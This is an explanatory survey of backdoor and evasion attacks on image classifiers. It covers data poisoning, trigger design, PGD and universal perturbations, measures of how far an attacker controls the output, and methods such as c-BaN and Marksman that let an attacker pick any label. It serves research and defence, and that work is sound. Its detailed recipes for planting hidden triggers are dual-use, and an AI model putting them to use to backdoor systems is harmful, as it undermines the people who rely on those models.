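# Controllable and Uncontrollable Backdoor Attacks on Machine Learning Models

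## Background: how backdoors and evasion attacks work

A backdoor attack alters a model before it goes into use so that it has a hidden behaviour. The altered model works normally until an input carries a trigger, such as a sticker, a word, a sound or a transformation of the whole input, which makes it misbehave. A backdoor is controllable if the attacker decides which output a triggered input gets, and uncontrollable if the output is wrong but the attacker can't choose which wrong output appears. Most papers call these backdoors "targeted" and "untargeted", and use the same terms for evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input. An uncontrollable backdoor and an untargeted evasion attack have the same visible result, a wrong output that the attacker didn't choose.

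### What a classifier learns, and where an attacker can interfere

Most research on these attacks concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. In a neural network classifier, the last layer produces a score for every label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write this as $F_\theta(x) = \arg\max f_\theta(x)$, where $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of scores and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

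In supervised learning, training starts from examples $x_i$ that already have labels $y_i$, and searches for the weights that make the total error on them as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the right label a low score. The formula contains no definition of a stop sign, so the network learns whatever regularities in the data lower the loss, whether they are genuine or planted by an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, reports research showing that backdoors can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

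According to the NIST taxonomy, an attacker can tamper during training with the data, their labels, the model's weights and the code of the learning algorithm. An attacker with access to the design can also build a backdoor into the network's architecture. Once the model is in use, the attacker can change its inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the openings for a backdoor by the ordinary business practice that creates them: building on third-party software, hiring cloud companies to train models, downloading pretrained models, collecting data from strangers on the internet, and training jointly with other parties. The paper adds tampering after deployment as a sixth opening, so the distinction between attacks before and during use is slightly less clear than most definitions suggest.

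### BadNets and the poisoning backdoor

The standard example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), describes a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user specifies the architecture, supplies the data, and accepts the model only if it is accurate enough on images the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer would ideally attach a second network that detects the trigger and then overrides the first. But the user would notice the extra parts, so the attacker must find weights that make a single network of the agreed architecture do both jobs.

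An attacker can find those weights by poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps a small patch on the copies, gives them the label the patch should produce, and mixes them in with the rest. Training then proceeds as usual. The poisoned pairs are extra terms in the sum above, and the network lowers its loss on them by learning that the patch goes with the label. After deployment, the attacker shows the model an image with the patch to get that label.

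In *BadNets* the attacker trains the model, and Gu and colleagues sometimes adjusted settings such as the step size to make the training converge. Controlling the training helps the attacker but isn't necessary. Gao and colleagues point out that a victim who collects poisoned data and trains on it honestly can also end up with a backdoored model.

Gu and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits, using a network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images, so none of those images could activate the backdoor. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. These networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and their error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points above that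 of a clean network, trained without interference. In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up. The error rate on triggered images was 0.56%, and on clean images the backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the clean one. Some filters in the backdoored network's first layer had come to respond specifically to the trigger.

The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. When the backdoor was designed to make the network mistake stop signs for speed limits, it worked on between 90% and 94% of the stop signs with a trigger, depending on which trigger was used. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed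 it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

They also trained a version in which the attacker gives up the choice of label. They gave each stamped sign a random wrong label, aiming only to make the network fail. Triggered accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model still gets right, fell to 1.3%. The clean model got 82% of the same stickered signs right, against 90% without stickers, so the sticker alone had only a small effect. Accuracy on clean images dropped more than in the digit experiment, from the clean model's 90% to 86.4%. With three classes, each sign had only two possible wrong labels, so this is a modest demonstration of unpredictability. Still, the founding paper of the field contains an uncontrollable backdoor alongside the controllable ones, and its definition of the attacker's goals covers both.

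A backdoor of this kind can survive some retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which come in five classes instead of three. The new network got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right and 61.6% of triggered ones. An equivalent network without the backdoor got 72.7% and 70.2%. When they strengthened the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor of 20 before the retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

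Any backdoor must meet two requirements. First, the altered model must perform about as well as a clean model on clean inputs, or the user will reject it. This requirement distinguishes backdoors from older poisoning attacks, which degrade a model's overall performance and which an ordinary accuracy test will usually expose. Second, the model must misbehave on triggered inputs, though definitions of misbehavior differ. Gu and colleagues require only that the output differ from an honestly trained model's, while Guo and colleagues require that triggered inputs from all the other classes receive one particular label, so they measure success on the assumption that the attacker wanted that label.

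### Labels and triggers

Researchers call the method in *BadNets* dirty-label poisoning because the attacker puts false labels on the stamped images. It remains the most common way to install a backdoor, according to *TED-LaST* (2025), although other attacks change the model's weights or structure directly. Its weakness is that a person who looks through the data may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies training data but cannot change the labels, which is realistic when someone else does the labelling. In malware detection, for example, attackers can submit files to a shared database, but antivirus tools label them.

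A clean-label attacker can put the trigger on images that already belong to the class the attacker wants. The network can recognise most of those images without the trigger, so it is less likely to learn to rely on the trigger. This would help explain why Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples.

Some clean-label poisoning attacks use no trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that target one particular test image. The attacker slightly changes correctly labelled training images so that they land close to the target in the network's internal representation. Training then assigns that whole region, including the target, to the altered images' class. Goldblum and colleagues class these as training-only attacks because the attacker never has to alter the target image, whereas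 a backdoor requires the attacker to interfere with both the training and the input.

Triggers have become much harder to spot since the yellow square. Attackers have blended faint patterns into whole images, used natural-looking reflections, and generated triggers that change with the input. In face recognition, researchers have used real sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Training creates the link between trigger and misbehaviour, so the attacker can choose almost any recognisable feature, including an innocuous one.

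### Evasion attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker takes a finished model that nobody has tampered with and looks for a change to the input that makes it err. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could change an image network's answer with alterations that a person can hardly see. They framed the attack as a search for the smallest change $\delta$ to an image $x$ such that the network classifies $x + \delta$ as a label $l$ chosen by the attacker and all the pixel values stay valid. In one of their illustrations, the network classifies every altered picture as an ostrich.

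The direction of a change to an input matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. The same network classified none correctly after much smaller changes computed specifically for it. Some of these altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, so their effect is not specific to a single training run.

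To find a harmful direction, an attacker who can see inside the model uses the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a fast method that moves every pixel by the same small amount in its own worst direction, in a single step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the rule for each step, which in slightly simplified notation is:

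$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back if it gets too far from the original, for instance if a pixel changes by more than the attacker allows. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. The result doesn't prove this, but PGD became the standard test of a model's robustness, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes.

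This version of PGD is untargeted, meaning that it pushes the image away from the right answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) describes the targeted version, which replaces the true label $y$ in the formula with the label the attacker wants, and the plus sign with a minus, so that each step lowers the loss for the chosen label. An evasion attacker can therefore choose the output mostly by changing the goal of the same search, though the search may be harder to complete.

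PGD has to compute a new change for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed change can work on most images. The algorithm goes through a set of images, and whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, it adds the smallest extra change that would do so, then shrinks the total back within the size limit if necessary. Using 10,000 images, the researchers computed a nearly invisible pattern for each of six networks and added it to 50,000 images that had not been used to compute it. Depending on the network, between 78% and 94% of the labels changed. These figures include every changed label, even when the network's original label was wrong and the new one was right. The pattern computed for one of the networks also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

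Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most of the images moved to a handful of "dominant" labels, and suggested that these labels cover large regions of the space of possible images. The labels emerged from the algorithm without anyone choosing them. An attacker could learn which labels are dominant by trying the pattern out, but would not be choosing them.

### The textbook contrast

Evasion and backdoor attacks can both make a car's vision system misread a stop sign. An evasion attacker computes stickers whose pattern exploits a weakness already present in an untampered network. A backdoor attacker corrupts the network first and can then use any sticker, including an ordinary Post-it. Textbook accounts distinguish the two attacks by when they happen, what access they need, and whether one pattern works many times.

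The simplest difference between evasion attacks and backdoors is timing. Evasion happens while the model is in use, whereas a backdoor must already be in place. Usage varies, though. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) uses "backdoor" for an attack that acts only at the time of use and has no trigger, which would be a form of evasion under the definitions here.

Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs. Evasion requires only control of the inputs and some knowledge of the model. The attacker may know the model's weights, send it queries (often fewer than a thousand), or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Someone who poisons a dataset may know nothing about the model that others will train on it, but must alter the data before training.

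Backdoors and evasion attacks are harder to distinguish when an evasion attack can be reused across inputs. An ordinary adversarial example works for one input, while a trigger works for any input the attacker adds it to. A universal perturbation also works for most inputs, so Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor, which exists in a model nobody has tampered with. They still see two differences. The attacker can choose any trigger, but the form of a universal perturbation depends on the model. Triggers also usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular label.

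A backdoor seems distinct from an evasion attack, and more powerful, largely because the attacker can choose the model's output. The NIST glossary even defines backdoor poisoning by behaviour that the adversary selects. The random-label version of the traffic sign network produces only errors, with no behaviour selected by the attacker, and an evasion attacker can cause errors in a clean model. What still distinguishes a backdoor from an evasion attack when the attacker cannot choose the output?

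## What it means for an attacker to control the output

An attacker controls a model's output to the extent that the model returns the label the attacker asked for. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) gives a notation for this. An ordinary poisoning attack uses a trigger function $T$, which adds the trigger to an input $x$, and a labelling function $\eta$, which turns the true label $y$ into the false one that the attacker wants the model to learn. The attack works on an input if $f(T(x)) = \eta(y)$, where $f$ is the altered model. The attacker must choose $\eta$ before training and cannot change it afterwards. Doan and colleagues let the attacker choose the label after training by making the trigger depend on the requested label $c$ as well. They require that $f(T(x,c)) = c$ for every input and label, while the model still classifies clean inputs correctly.

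Real backdoors meet this condition only some of the time, so control is best treated as a probability:

$$\text{control} = \Pr_{(x,y),\,c}\big[f(T(x,c)) = c \mid c \neq y\big]$$

The probability is an average over inputs and over the labels the attacker may want, excluding inputs that already have the requested label. It therefore depends heavily on which labels the attacker may want. For example, a backdoor that makes the model classify every triggered traffic sign as a speed limit gives complete control to an attacker who only ever wants speed limits, but very little to one who might want any sign in the catalogue.

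Suppose there are $K$ classes and the trigger is the same whichever label the attacker wants. Each triggered input then gets a single label, which can match at most one of the $K-1$ wrong labels the attacker might want. If the attacker is equally likely to want each of those, control can't exceed $1/(K-1)$, or 11% with ten classes, however reliably the backdoor works. To exceed this limit, the attacker needs to vary something at the time of use, usually the trigger.

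An average success rate can also hide how much an attacker's control varies between labels. Doan and colleagues tested every wrong label as the target for every test image. One comparison method, which used a different reflection as the trigger for each handwritten digit, succeeded 34% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for one digit and less than 1% of the time for two others.

### Grades of control

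In the simplest kind of controllable backdoor, the attacker fixes one label during training, and the model is meant to assign it to every input that contains the trigger. Researchers call this an all-to-one attack, and most work on backdoors is about it.

The attacker can instead fix a mapping, so that the output label depends on the input's true class. The usual "all-to-all" version maps each class to the next one and the last class back to the first: $\eta(y) = (y+1) \bmod K$. Gu and colleagues, for example, trained a digit network to add one to every triggered digit. Despite the name, an all-to-all attack gives each input only one possible target, as Doan and colleagues point out. The attacker can choose the output only by choosing which input to put the trigger on. To get a 3 from the digit network, the attacker has to present a 2 with the trigger.

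An all-to-all backdoor is harder to install because the network has to recognise the true class before it can apply the mapping. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog will probably send the triggered cat to the wrong target too, so accuracy on clean images should be a rough ceiling on the attack's success rate. The results in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) fit this. The all-to-all attack succeeded on 98.5% of triggered images of handwritten digits, 98.1% of German traffic signs and 93.2% of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), each about one percentage point below the same network's accuracy on clean images. In *WaNet* (2021), where the trigger is a slight warping of the image, the lowest all-to-all success rate was 78.6%. The paper attributes the drop from its single-label results to the target changing from input to input.

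Adding target classes lowers the success rate more when the attacker can poison only a little data. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) treats all-to-one and all-to-all attacks as the two ends of a scale. It divides the classes into groups and gives each group its own target, using the same trigger throughout. With 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

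Wang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by changing the mapping. Their method groups similar classes together, because a network can separate a group of cats and dogs from the other classes more easily than a group of dogs and trucks. It then gives each group a target far from it in the network's internal representation. With ten targets, this sends cats to "ship" and trucks to "bird". The gains reached 28 percentage points in some settings, though with ten targets on CIFAR-10 they averaged about 6. But an attacker who lets an algorithm pick the mapping gives up some of the control that made the mapping useful. Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the attacker fixes the pairs that matter and the algorithm chooses the rest.

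Attackers may also accept a lower success rate because many defences look for a single target. Neural Cleanse, for example, computes the smallest pattern that would push images into each label, and raises an alarm if one label needs an unusually small pattern. When Wang and colleagues used several targets, no label stood out. They tested six defences in all, with 5% of the data poisoned. Each defence cut the all-to-one attack's success rate from 97.4% to about 12% or less, but the multi-target attacks stayed above 70% in half of the tests.

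An attacker has partial control when they choose a set of labels but leave the selection within it to chance, as in the "controlled untargeted" backdoor in *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025). This is an ordinary all-to-one attack if the set contains only one label, while an attacker who includes every wrong label has decided only that the output should be wrong.

An attacker has the most control with a backdoor that lets them choose any label for each input, which Doan and colleagues set out to build. At the other extreme, the attacker cannot choose the label at all, and the easiest way to train such a backdoor is to give the poisoned images random labels. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) draws each random label from all the classes except the true one. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), a study of several triggers in one dataset, draws from all $K$ classes, so about one poisoned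 image in $K$ keeps its correct label. With ten classes, about a tenth of the poisoned data would then teach the network to ignore the trigger.

### Chosen, predictable and selectable outputs

Control and predictability are easy to confuse. An output is chosen in advance if the attacker decided on it before the model went into use, predictable if someone can work out the next output by running a few tests, and selectable if the attacker can still pick it when presenting the input. In an all-to-one backdoor, the attacker chooses the output in advance and anyone with the trigger can predict it, but nobody can change it after training.

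The output of a universal perturbation can be predictable even if the attacker did not choose it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a few labels dominated the outputs, and later work suggests that this pattern is general. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), untargeted universal perturbations usually push most images towards a single label. *FG-UAP* (2022) measures this with a dominance ratio, the share of all predictions that fall on the $k$ most frequent labels. Without the perturbation, each label would account for about 0.1% of predictions. With it, a few labels accounted for a very large share on every network tested, and the most frequent was always the label that the network assigned to the perturbation alone when it was input as an image. An attacker could therefore learn the most likely output with a single query. Wu and Zhang describe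 the errors from universal perturbations as inherently unpredictable, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

A backdoor's output can also be predictable to the attacker but not to the defender, because predictability depends on what each of them already knows. An attacker who installs an arbitrary mapping over a thousand classes knows which class the model will assign to each triggered input. A defender who tries the trigger on twenty images sees twenty unrelated mistakes, and would need at least one test per class to reconstruct the mapping.

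Repeated attempts can partly make up for a lack of control. Suppose a backdoor spreads its outputs evenly over ten labels, and each new photograph of the same object gets an independent random label. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label and can take ten photographs has a 65% chance of getting it at least once. This helps only if the attacker can see the outputs and discard the unwanted ones before they have any effect, which is possible when uploading pictures to a website but not when a car is driving past a sign.

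### Measuring success

Three measures cover most of what experiments report. The targeted success rate for a requested label $c$ is

$$S_c = \Pr\big[f(T(x,c)) = c \mid y \neq c\big]$$

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) uses this formula for a backdoor with one fixed label. The condition $y \neq c$ excludes inputs that already belong to the requested class. Without it, correct classifications of those inputs would count as attack successes even if the model ignored the trigger completely. For a fixed mapping, the requested label is $\eta(y)$, and the rate is the share of inputs to which the model assigns that label.

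The untargeted success rate and the triggered accuracy need no requested label:

$$U = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) \neq y\big], \qquad R = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y\big] = 1 - U$$

An example shows how much $U$ and $R$ leave out. A test set has ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, with 100 images each, and an attacker wants triggered images assigned to class 0. Model A assigns every triggered image to class 0. Model B assigns every triggered image to class 7, which nobody chose. Model C spreads the triggered images of each class evenly over all ten labels.

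| Model | Output on triggered images | Triggered accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success for class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always class 0, as requested | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| B | Always class 7 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| C | Each label equally often | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Models A and B each get 100 of the 1,000 images right, because each gives every image a single label, which is correct for one class. Model C also gets 100 right, 10 in each class. Of the 900 images outside class 0, A labels all as class 0, B labels none that way and C labels 90. A researcher who reported only the drop in accuracy would describe the three models identically, though the attacker has full control over A's output and none over B's or C's.

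Model B's targeted success for class 7 is 100%. B would appear to be as controllable as A if the researcher chose the most common output as the target after seeing the results. Targeted success is evidence of control only if someone recorded the target label before the test. Model C's 10% isn't evidence of control, since outputs spread evenly over ten labels would match any target label 10% of the time.

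A fourth model moves triggered images from each class to the next, so it has 0% accuracy on triggered images and 100% untargeted success. Its targeted success for class 0 is only 11%, similar to C's, because only images from class 9 end up there. Its success rate is 100% when measured against its own mapping.

Some real attacks closely resemble B, and others resemble C. A universal perturbation with a strongly dominant label behaves like B. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a result similar to C. Untargeted PGD caused many errors in backdoored CIFAR-10 networks but did not favour the backdoor's target label, because it does not optimise for any particular wrong label.

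Untargeted success also needs a comparison with a clean model. In the traffic sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the clean network misclassified 18% of the stickered signs. The formula above counts those errors as untargeted success, even though that network has no backdoor.

Targeted success and triggered accuracy are more informative together. In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that the two can't add up to more than 100%. This holds only if both rates use the same inputs. Model A's figures in the table add up to 110% because the triggered accuracy includes images from class 0 and the targeted success rate leaves them out. On the 900 images from the other classes, A's triggered accuracy is zero.

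The remainder, up to 100%, is the share of inputs that received a wrong label the attacker didn't choose. After a defence, this gap shows how often the attacker lost control of the output but the label was still wrong. Wu and colleagues found that the gap grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 with 10 to Tiny ImageNet with 200. When there are more classes, a network that no longer responds to the trigger has more wrong labels it can output.

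Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found a direction in the internal activity of 33 backdoored image models that represented the trigger, and removed it from the weights. The average share of triggered images given the attacker's chosen label fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and the share classified correctly rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. The attacker had lost nearly all control over the output, but more than a third of triggered images were still misclassified, because the remaining 29% got some other wrong label. Much of that 29% is ordinary error, since the repaired models classified only 82% of clean images correctly. Karayalçin and colleagues think that the trigger's distortion of the image explains at least part of the rest.

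Success rates are harder to compare across tasks. An object detector draws boxes around many things in one picture and labels each one. *DETOUR* (2026), a study of backdoors in such systems, counts a targeted attack as successful if at least one box gets the attacker's label, and an untargeted attack as successful if at least one box gets a wrong label. A crowded street scene gives an attack many chances to succeed, so a 90% success rate for a detector may reflect a weaker effect than 90% for a classifier.

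### Conflicting vocabulary

Researchers define "targeted" and "untargeted" backdoors differently. Gu and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker specifies the output exactly, for example by swapping two labels, so a fixed mapping counts as targeted. Karayalçin and colleagues call an attack targeted only if it aims at one specific class, and untargeted if it aims at wrong predictions in general. The all-to-all mapping fits neither of their categories well.

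As a result, papers give the same formula opposite names. *WaNet* calls $(y+1) \bmod K$ a multi-target attack and checks whether each image is assigned to the next class. Yang and colleagues call it untargeted, group it with random labels, and count any misclassification as a success. Both choices are defensible, since a regular mapping may well be the easiest way for an attacker who only wants errors to cause them. But a misclassification rate can't show whether the network learned the mapping or just stopped recognising the images. If it learned the mapping, the attacker has a controllable backdoor, whatever the attacker intended.

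In research on poisoning, "targeted" often has a different meaning. Turner and colleagues use it for attacks that make a model misclassify particular test inputs, such as a single photograph. The attacker chooses these inputs but may not care which wrong labels the model gives them.

"Controllable" is ambiguous too. Wu and colleagues divide backdoor attacks into "data poisoning" and "training controllable". Training controllable means that the attacker controls the training process as well as the data, which is unrelated to how many outputs the attacker can choose from. They list *WaNet* as training controllable, although its standard version forces every triggered image into one label. The basic *BadNets* method can install a different target for every class, although they list it under data poisoning.

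## Backdoors that let the attacker pick any label

The simplest way to let an attacker choose the label at the time of use is to install a *BadNets* backdoor for every class, each with its own patch as the trigger. The attacker then stamps an input with the patch for the label they want. Doan and colleagues built such an attack as a comparison for their own method, Marksman. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the patches produced the chosen label 49% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 38% of the time on German traffic signs. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they worked 0.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

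### Why separate triggers get in each other's way

Part of the difficulty is that the poisoned images have to be divided among many triggers. An all-to-one attack uses all of them to link one trigger to one label, whereas splitting 10% of the data between 200 triggers leaves 0.05% for each. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) points out that attacks with one target usually poison hundreds of images for it. Doing the same for every class of a large dataset would mean poisoning more than 10% of the data. When Doan and colleagues poisoned half of the training images, the separate patches worked 95% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, but accuracy on clean images fell by 5 percentage points.

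Triggers can also interfere with one another inside the model. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, found in preliminary experiments that planting many triggers by poisoning sharply reduced the attack's success and hurt the model's performance on its normal task. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SFIBA*, attribute the interference to triggers that are too similar. If a network detects two triggers with largely the same neurons, it has trouble linking them to different labels. Two of their triggers that shared a location and colour channel, and differed only in the pattern's direction, each worked about 90% of the time. In the full attack, which keeps triggers further apart, the average success rate was above 99%.

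Early attacks could get only a few labels out of one trigger. One-to-N used different strengths of the same patch for different labels, and a related attack used the three colour channels of the image. According to Doan and colleagues, the first could reach at most four labels and the second at most three.

Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by attaching a second network to the model instead of training the backdoor into it. This network has 32 neurons, takes one small square of the image as input, and recognises 4,368 black-and-white patterns. Each pattern in use stands for a label. When the small network recognises one, a merging layer lets its output override the main model's. Otherwise, the small network has no effect. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with every label as a target, and the main model lost no accuracy because its weights never changed. The attacker needs no training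 data but must be able to add parts to the model. Gu and colleagues had set this design aside in *BadNets* as too easy to notice.

### Drawing the trigger to order

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues kept the backdoor inside the model's weights. Their simplest method divides the image into regions, one for each label. The attacker chooses a label by putting a small patch of random noise anywhere in its region, and the patch's pattern doesn't matter. This worked almost every time for every label on three small datasets with eight or ten classes, and the attacker only had to poison the training data. But no two labels can share a position, which limits how many labels fit in an image. The model may also learn other patterns more easily than random noise.

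Their most advanced method, the conditional Backdoor Generating Network (c-BaN), removes both limits. It is a small network that takes the requested label and a list of random numbers and outputs a patch. The patch has to make the model predict that label, and the random numbers vary the patch's appearance, so the attacker can produce many triggers for the same label. Patches for different labels can appear in the same place.

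The attacker trains c-BaN together with the classifier. In each round, c-BaN generates patches for various labels, and the attacker adds them to training images. The classifier learns from two losses, one for its errors on clean images and one for its errors in assigning the target labels to patched images. The second loss also updates c-BaN, so c-BaN learns to generate patches that this particular classifier can recognise more easily as the classifier learns to recognise them.

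The attack again produced each target label almost every time. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored classifier got 92% of clean images right, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. The attack worked with up to 16 possible patch positions, but when Salem and colleagues allowed the patch to go anywhere, both the attack's success rate and the accuracy on clean images fell sharply.

c-BaN in this form assumes that the attacker runs the training, and on handwritten digits it needed about 30% of the data to carry triggers. Salem and colleagues then dropped the first assumption. They trained c-BaN on CIFAR-10, used the finished generator to poison a dataset of handwritten digits, and trained a new classifier on the result in the ordinary way. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time, with only about 10% of the data poisoned, even though the generator had learned its patches from pictures of animals and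 vehicles.

### Marksman

The patches in c-BaN depend on the label but not on the image. Marksman's triggers depend on both, and they cover the whole image as faint noise. In the notation used earlier, the trigger function is

$$T(x,c) = x + g(x,c), \qquad \|g(x,c)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $g$ is a network that draws the noise for image $x$ and requested label $c$, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. An attacker who wants a different label gives $g$ a different $c$.

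Marksman trains the trigger function and the classifier in alternation. The classifier's weights change to reduce

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f(x), y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f(T(x,c)), c)$$

The first term keeps the classifier accurate on clean images, and the second teaches it to return the requested label, which Marksman draws from the wrong labels for each image. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The trigger function's weights change to reduce

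$$\sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f(T(x,c)), c) \;-\; \beta\,\|g(x,c)\|_2$$

The first part is the same backdoor loss. The second rewards larger patterns within the limit $\epsilon$, because otherwise training could settle on noise in a few scattered pixels. Doan and colleagues updated the classifier at every step but the trigger function only once per pass through the data. Updating both at every step would slow training, because the classifier would be learning triggers that kept changing.

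With 10% of the data poisoned, Marksman produced the requested label 100% of the time on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 99.7% on German traffic signs and 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The classifiers lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. On the two ten-class datasets, even the least successful label worked 99.7% of the time. This is almost complete control by the definition given earlier. Tang and colleagues had already built an attack that could send an input to any class in 2020, using their attached network, although Doan and colleagues call Marksman the first. Marksman's advance was to do this with a nearly invisible trigger and a model of the normal architecture, on a dataset with 200 classes.

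Doan and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model and controls the whole training process, as a dishonest training company would. Once the model is in use, the attacker must also run each image through the trigger function before it reaches the classifier. This is easy with an uploaded file but hard with a road sign. With c-BaN, an attacker could print the trigger patch and stick it on the sign.

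Marksman may depend less on controlling the training than its threat model suggests. In one experiment, Doan and colleagues froze a trained trigger function and used it only to poison data for a second classifier, which they trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, the attack succeeded at least 99.1% of the time, even when the second classifier had a different architecture. An attacker could apparently do the joint training on their own and then only supply poisoned data. Yin and colleagues doubt that the triggers would work on a model with a very different structure, and both architectures in the experiment were convolutional networks. Doan and colleagues suspect that the triggers transfer because learning to generate them is related to generating adversarial examples, which also often work on several models.

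### Sharing features between classes

The poisoning attacks described so far all need a substantial share of poisoned data. Schneider and colleagues cut that share to a small fraction of a percent while raising the number of classes to 1,000. Their attacker can change images and labels in a dataset collected from the web but has no access to the victim's model or training. The attacker uses a public image classifier as a stand-in for the victim's model.

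This method gives related classes similar triggers. Two dog breeds share many features, so their triggers should share parts too. When the model trains on a poisoned image for one breed, it then also learns most of the trigger for the other. The triggers become less distinct, but their shared parts follow similarities between classes that a classifier has to learn anyway.

To build the triggers, the attacker passes some images from each class through the public classifier and takes its internal representation of them. A standard statistical method compresses this to the 30 dimensions that best separate the classes. Each class then gets a code of 30 bits. If $\mu_{y,i}$ is the average position of class $y$ along dimension $i$, and $m_i$ is the average of those positions over all classes, then

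$$b_i(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu_{y,i} > m_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The trigger shows the code either as a grid of black and white squares in a corner of the image or as coloured rectangles blended faintly over the whole image. After training, the attacker picks a label, looks up its code and adds the matching trigger to an image. The model has in effect learned 30 small signals and what their combinations mean, instead of 1,000 unrelated patches.

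Schneider and colleagues compared the grids with separately planted triggers, one for each class. These triggers were random coloured grids of the same size and in the same place. Both attacks targeted all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet dataset.

| Poisoned images | Share of the data | Shared-feature grids | Separate grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
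| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

In the first row, with two poisoned images per class, the separate grids did no better than chance. With eight per class, they worked perfectly and overtook the shared-feature grids. The model learned the shared-feature grids gradually, but it learned the separate grids only late in training, once it had begun to memorise individual images, so the separate grids tended to work either completely or not at all.

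The perfect score in the last row complicates the usual explanation of why separate triggers fail. Doan and colleagues tested separate patches on Tiny ImageNet with roughly 50 poisoned images per class, several times as many as in that row, and the patches did no better than chance. The number of poisoned images therefore can't be the whole explanation, and patch design and training length probably matter a good deal.

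The shared-feature grids levelled off near 96% because, as Schneider and colleagues explain, 30 bits are too few to tell all the classes apart. The codes describe features, so very similar classes can get the same or nearly the same code, even though 30 bits could in principle number a billion classes. The similarity that makes the attack efficient therefore also limits how precisely the attacker can choose a label.

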